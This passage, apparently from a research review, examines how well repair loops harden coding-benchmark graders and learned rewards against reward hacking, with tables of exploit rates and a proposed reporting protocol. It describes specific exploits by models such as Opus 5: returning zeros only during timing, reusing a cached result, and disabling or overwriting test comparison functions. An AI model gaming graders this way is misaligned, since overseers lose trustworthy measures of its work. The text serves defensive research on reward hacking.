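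Zeng and colleagues reported stronger defences in October, after moving the graders into separate containers. They tested 310 tasks from Terminal Bench, KernelBench and SETA, with three attempts per task. Before repair, Claude Opus 5 exploited 295 of them without help. After repair, 94 of those 295 were still exploited in at least one of three further attempts.

Most of the failures were in SETA, where attacks still succeeded on half of the 155 tasks. They succeeded on 18 of 102 tasks in Terminal Bench and none of the 53 in KernelBench. These add up to 96, so at least two tasks that Opus 5 had failed to exploit before repair were exploited afterwards. Chance could easily explain this, because three attempts is a small sample. If one attack in five succeeds on a task, all three attempts will fail 51% of the time, so some of the 201 tasks probably still have a loophole that Opus 5 can find.

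### Attackers who can read the grader

Zeng and colleagues also let attackers read the graders. With this access, Opus 5's attacks on Terminal Bench succeeded in 99.3% of attempts before repair and 63.1% after. Round 0 in the table is the grader in its separate container, before any patches.

| Rounds of repair | Success when able to read the grader | Fall per round since the row above (percentage points) | Success without help |
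|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.1% | – | 30.1% |
| 2 | 76.8% | 9.7 | 18.3% |
| 5 | 72.9% | 1.3 | 13.1% |
| 10 | 67.0% | 1.2 | 12.7% |
| 15 | 63.1% | 0.8 | 12.1% |

The first two rounds brought more than half of the loop's total improvement. At the final pace, reaching a failure rate of zero would take about 80 more rounds, and the pace is slowing. The last two rows differ by only about 12 attacks out of 306, so individual steps are noisy, but the overall decline in the failure rate is clear.

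The attacks that still succeed after repair cluster in particular tasks. If each attempt had the same 63.1% chance of success on every task, about 95% of tasks would be exploited at least once in three attempts. Only 71.6% were, and on those tasks about 88% of attempts succeeded. Repair apparently tends either to secure a task against these attackers or to leave it vulnerable to most of their attempts. The 63.1% average doesn't show this difference, which matters in training because an agent can return to the vulnerable tasks repeatedly.

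The gap between informed and uninformed attackers is widest on KernelBench. After repair, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol each failed in all 159 unaided attempts, and hints helped neither model. With the grader's code, Opus 5 succeeded in 81.1% of attempts and GPT-5.6-Sol in 62.9%.

Isolation explains most of the first result. Moving the grader to its own container and the timing to a separate process had already cut Opus 5's unaided success from 93.1% to 3.1%, before the first patch. But the grader still has to run the submitted program to time it, and the remaining flaws were in how it does this. In a task on averaging an array, the loop's attacker returned correct results during checking and zeros during timing. The fixer made the grader check the timed results too. The attacker then computed one correct result and kept returning the stored copy, which worked because every timed call used the same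 input. An attacker who can't see when the grader checks, when it times and which inputs it reuses would have to guess.

So the 0% reflects how hard the loopholes are to discover, and many of them remain. The informed rate matters more for public benchmarks, because their graders are often online. In private training the agent starts uninformed, but it makes far more than 159 attempts. If one attempt in 1,000 found the loophole, there would be an 85% chance that all 159 attempts missed it. In 40,960 attempts, the number Lu and colleagues used, the agent would find it about 40 times even if it learned nothing during the run.

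### One-off and iterative repair

As an alternative to the loop, Zeng and colleagues had the attacker collect up to 15 successful exploits of each separated grader. The fixer then saw all of them and wrote a single patch. The table compares this method with the loop and with versions of the loop that lack one component. All rates are for attacks by Opus 5 on Terminal Bench.

| Version | No hints | Published exploits as hints | Able to read the grader |
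|---|---|---|---|
| Original graders | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Full loop | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |
| One-off repair, with checks on honest solutions | 24.5% | 15.4% | 83.3% |
| One-off repair, without those checks | 18.6% | 8.8% | 72.5% |
| Loop whose attacker can't read the grader | 25.8% | 15.7% | 91.2% |
| Loop that can't change which files the grader receives | 24.2% | 14.1% | 86.6% |
| Loop without a separate container | 33.3% | 82.0% | 92.8% |

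The one-off patch did worse against informed attackers than the loop did after two rounds, with the same protection for honest solutions. The one-off repair cost only about a sixth as much per task, which may explain part of the difference. But some exploits only become possible after a patch. In a task on fixing the astronomy library Astropy, the attacker disabled a comparison function that the tests borrowed from another library. The fixer wrote a replacement, and the next attack overwrote the replacement, so no collection of attacks on the original grader could have included that second attack. The one-off patch still relied on the borrowed function, and informed attacks beat it three times out of three, while the loop's final grader withstood all three.

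When the loop's own attacker had no access to the grader, patching hardly helped against informed attackers, whose success rate fell from 96.1% to 91.2%. Giving the grader a separate container made the most difference against published exploits, because all eight tamper with programs that the grader shares with the agent. After that change, Opus 5 did worse with these exploits as hints than without them. A list of known exploits can therefore go out of date as soon as the set-up changes, and a low success rate among attackers given the list is then weak evidence of safety.

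Zhong and colleagues tested the value of grader access and of sharing patches between tasks. Their Terminal Bench baseline combines several runs, so it differs slightly from the figures above.

| Loop | KernelBench, no hints | KernelBench, hints | Terminal Bench, no hints | Terminal Bench, hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 76% | 62% | 42.3% | 51.6% |
| Grader access and shared patches | 0% | 0% | 16.9% | 39.5% |
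| Grader access only | 0% | 2% | 24.0% | 45.9% |
| Shared patches only | 0% | 6% | 22.3% | 56.2% |
| Neither | 20% | 52% | not reported | not reported |

On Terminal Bench, the success rate of published exploits rose from 51.6% against the original graders to 56.2% against those repaired by the loop without grader access, a difference that could be chance. After a model judge removed honest solutions, the rise was from 42.9% to 50.7%, which is unlikely to be chance. Zhong and colleagues think the loop's attacker never tried exploits of this kind, so the patches did nothing to stop them and added shell code that they could hijack.

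### When the loop's own attacker gives up

The last row of the table also shows that a loop can wrongly classify a grader as robust. The KernelBench loop, run with neither advantage, did so after two rounds. Claude Opus 4.7 then succeeded in 61% of unaided attacks and 44% of hinted ones, the same rates as against the original grader.

Results that rest on the repair loop's own search for counterexamples call for caution. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes a loop for reward models that are neural networks scoring a language model's answers. Its attack looks for answers that one reward model scores above a good ordinary answer, but for which an uncertainty measure based on two reward models is very high. Each round adds about 1,000 of these answers to the training data as rejected examples and trains a new reward model from scratch. The researchers stopped after two rounds,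 when the attack no longer worked. That is a good sign, but a different attack might still have succeeded.

Wang and colleagues report that their find-and-patch system cut the share of hackable tasks from nearly 100% to under 10% on four benchmarks, and fully patched two of them, WebArena and OSWorld, within three rounds. If the system that wrote the patches also did the final count, this result too shows only that one attacker could find no more hacks in the tasks counted as fixed.

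### New training runs

A learned reward can work for the agent that trained alongside it but fail for a new agent. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) showed this for rewards learned from preferences in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, by freezing each finished reward and training new agents on it from random weights. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, they kept the number of preference comparisons at 2,000 and varied how long the original agent trained while the reward was being learned, up to 8 million steps. Longer training improved the original agent, but new agents trained on the resulting reward performed worse.

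McKinney and colleagues suspect that the well-trained agents supplied mostly good runs, so the reward network had few examples of the clumsy behaviour that every new agent starts with. A repair loop that keeps training the same policy from round to round could have the same problem.

In a grid world with two rooms, the original agents mostly stayed in the room with the reward. A single reward network gave falsely high values to parts of the other room, and some new agents ended up with almost no true return. Averaging five reward networks fixed this, and every new agent did at least as well as the original. The original agents performed about equally well with one network or five, so a designer who watched only them could not have told which reward was safe to reuse. Longer training did not cause this problem in a smaller grid world.

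Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran the same kind of test on rewards they had repaired using preferences. In the traffic, insulin and pandemic environments, new policies trained with different seeds again came close to the best achievable return. This is encouraging, but the appendix shows the results as curves averaged over three seeds and doesn't report how many runs failed. Even three successes out of three would only rule out failure rates above 63% with 95% confidence.

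*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on a reward learned from people's judgements. The iterated version repeatedly collects new judgements, retrains the reward model and optimises the policy again. On the AlpacaFarm benchmark, policies tended to exploit the reward model less with each iteration, though performance gains diminished. Restarting each policy from the base model was robust. Policies that started in other ways often failed to recover from early exploitation, even as the reward models improved. A test of a repaired reward should therefore start from a policy that has not been trained on earlier rewards, because exploitation learned from those rewards may otherwise be mistaken for a flaw in the repaired one.

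### Longer training

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also trained policies for longer than the repair loop had. Performance held steady or improved in the traffic and pandemic environments but eventually got worse in insulin dosing. They recommend training new policies for the same number of steps as during the repair. This is practical, but it makes the reward safe only for a given amount of optimisation, and a larger network might reach the same fault within the original number of steps.

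The decline in insulin dosing could come from a loophole or from unstable training. Plotting the return under the repaired reward next to the true return would help show which. If the repaired reward's return keeps rising while the true return falls, the agent is exploiting a loophole, but if both fall, training has probably become unstable.

In Lu and colleagues' experiments, an agent trained with unrepaired graders hardly cheated during the first 50 training steps, or 12,800 attempts. Sustained cheating began at step 72, and exploits made up 66% of attempts in the last ten of the 160 steps. A tester who stopped at step 50 would therefore have passed graders that the agent later exploited.

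The same experiments also tested how well repairing graders before training prevents an agent from exploiting new ones. When each patch was applied only to its own task, exploits made up 84.7% of the agent's later attempts on new tasks with unrepaired graders, compared with 83.0% after no repair. When patches were also copied to similar tasks, the figure was 0.3%, even though 64 of the 256 training tasks could still be exploited. Lu and colleagues think these were too few for the agent to learn to cheat within 160 steps. A longer run might have produced a different result.

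Checking a repair with training logs takes less effort. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) compares the pass rates of coding attempts that contain known shortcuts with the overall pass rate. In an environment where the known leaks had been closed, attempts that searched the project's history for the answer, tampered with the tests or overfitted to the visible ones all passed less often than average. This suggests that the shortcuts no longer help attempts pass. But agents may use shortcuts mainly on hard tasks, where they would pass less often anyway, so a comparison within each task would be more convincing.

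### New configurations

There is little evidence on new configurations. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) trained a reward network on an expert's behaviour in a small grid world and then changed the grid. Adding a second goal distorted the network's outputs, but an agent trained on them still behaved well. When the added object instead destroyed the goal, the learned reward would have led an agent straight to that object, for a true return of zero. A tester therefore has to train an agent in the new configuration, or at least work out what the best policy under the learned reward would do there, because comparing reward values is not enough.

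Lu and colleagues tested their agents on 64 new tasks with two kinds of loophole that had not appeared in training. One group of tasks stored encoded answers in an environment variable, and the other had an old copy of the answers in a hidden folder. The agent trained without repair never exploited the first loophole but exploited the second in 52% of attempts. Agents whose rewards were repaired during training exploited neither in 512 attempts each.

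These graders were unrepaired, so the test measures whether the agents had picked up a habit of cheating, not whether the patches would work on new tasks. The model had not exploited either loophole before this training, so repair seems to have prevented the habit from forming. Some agents trained with penalties for detected exploits did equally well. A direct test of the patches would copy them to new tasks and check whether they withstand both an attacker and a training run.

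### A protocol for reporting fresh failures

The published rates are hard to compare because the studies gave attackers different information and different numbers of attempts. A designer could make them comparable by reporting each repaired reward in the same way:

1. Freeze the reward and list everything the loop used, including attackers, hints, seeds, network sizes, training lengths and configurations. Nothing on this list counts as fresh.
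2. Attack the reward with at least two models that the loop did not use, one of them stronger than the loop's attacker. Test each without help, with published exploits and with the grader's code, and run the same tests on the original reward.
3. Train new agents from clean starting weights, some of them with a larger network, and count how many learn behaviour that the judge rejects.
4. Continue some of these runs to several times the loop's training length. Record the proxy return and the judged performance at regular intervals, and note when they part.
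5. Repeat the attacks and training on held-out configurations, and report separately on configurations outside the loop's range.
6. Beside each failure rate, give the share of honest solutions that still pass and the number of tasks excluded from the test.

Each result should include the number of failures, the number of trials, and an upper limit on the failure rate. For example, one failure in 20 training runs gives an upper limit of 22% at 95% confidence. The trials have to be independent. Three attempts on the same task share its loopholes, so 159 attempts on 53 tasks count as only 53 trials for a claim about new tasks.

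For Opus 5 on KernelBench, the entry would record that the model exploited none of the 53 tasks without help, which puts an upper limit of 5.5% on the exploit rate. With access to the grader, it exploited 47. The entry would also record that 98.1% of Opus 5's honest attempts passed, and that there were no results for new training runs, longer training or new configurations. If the designer uses any of the failures for another repair, the attacks, seeds and configurations that produced them go on the list in step 1, and the next test needs new ones.
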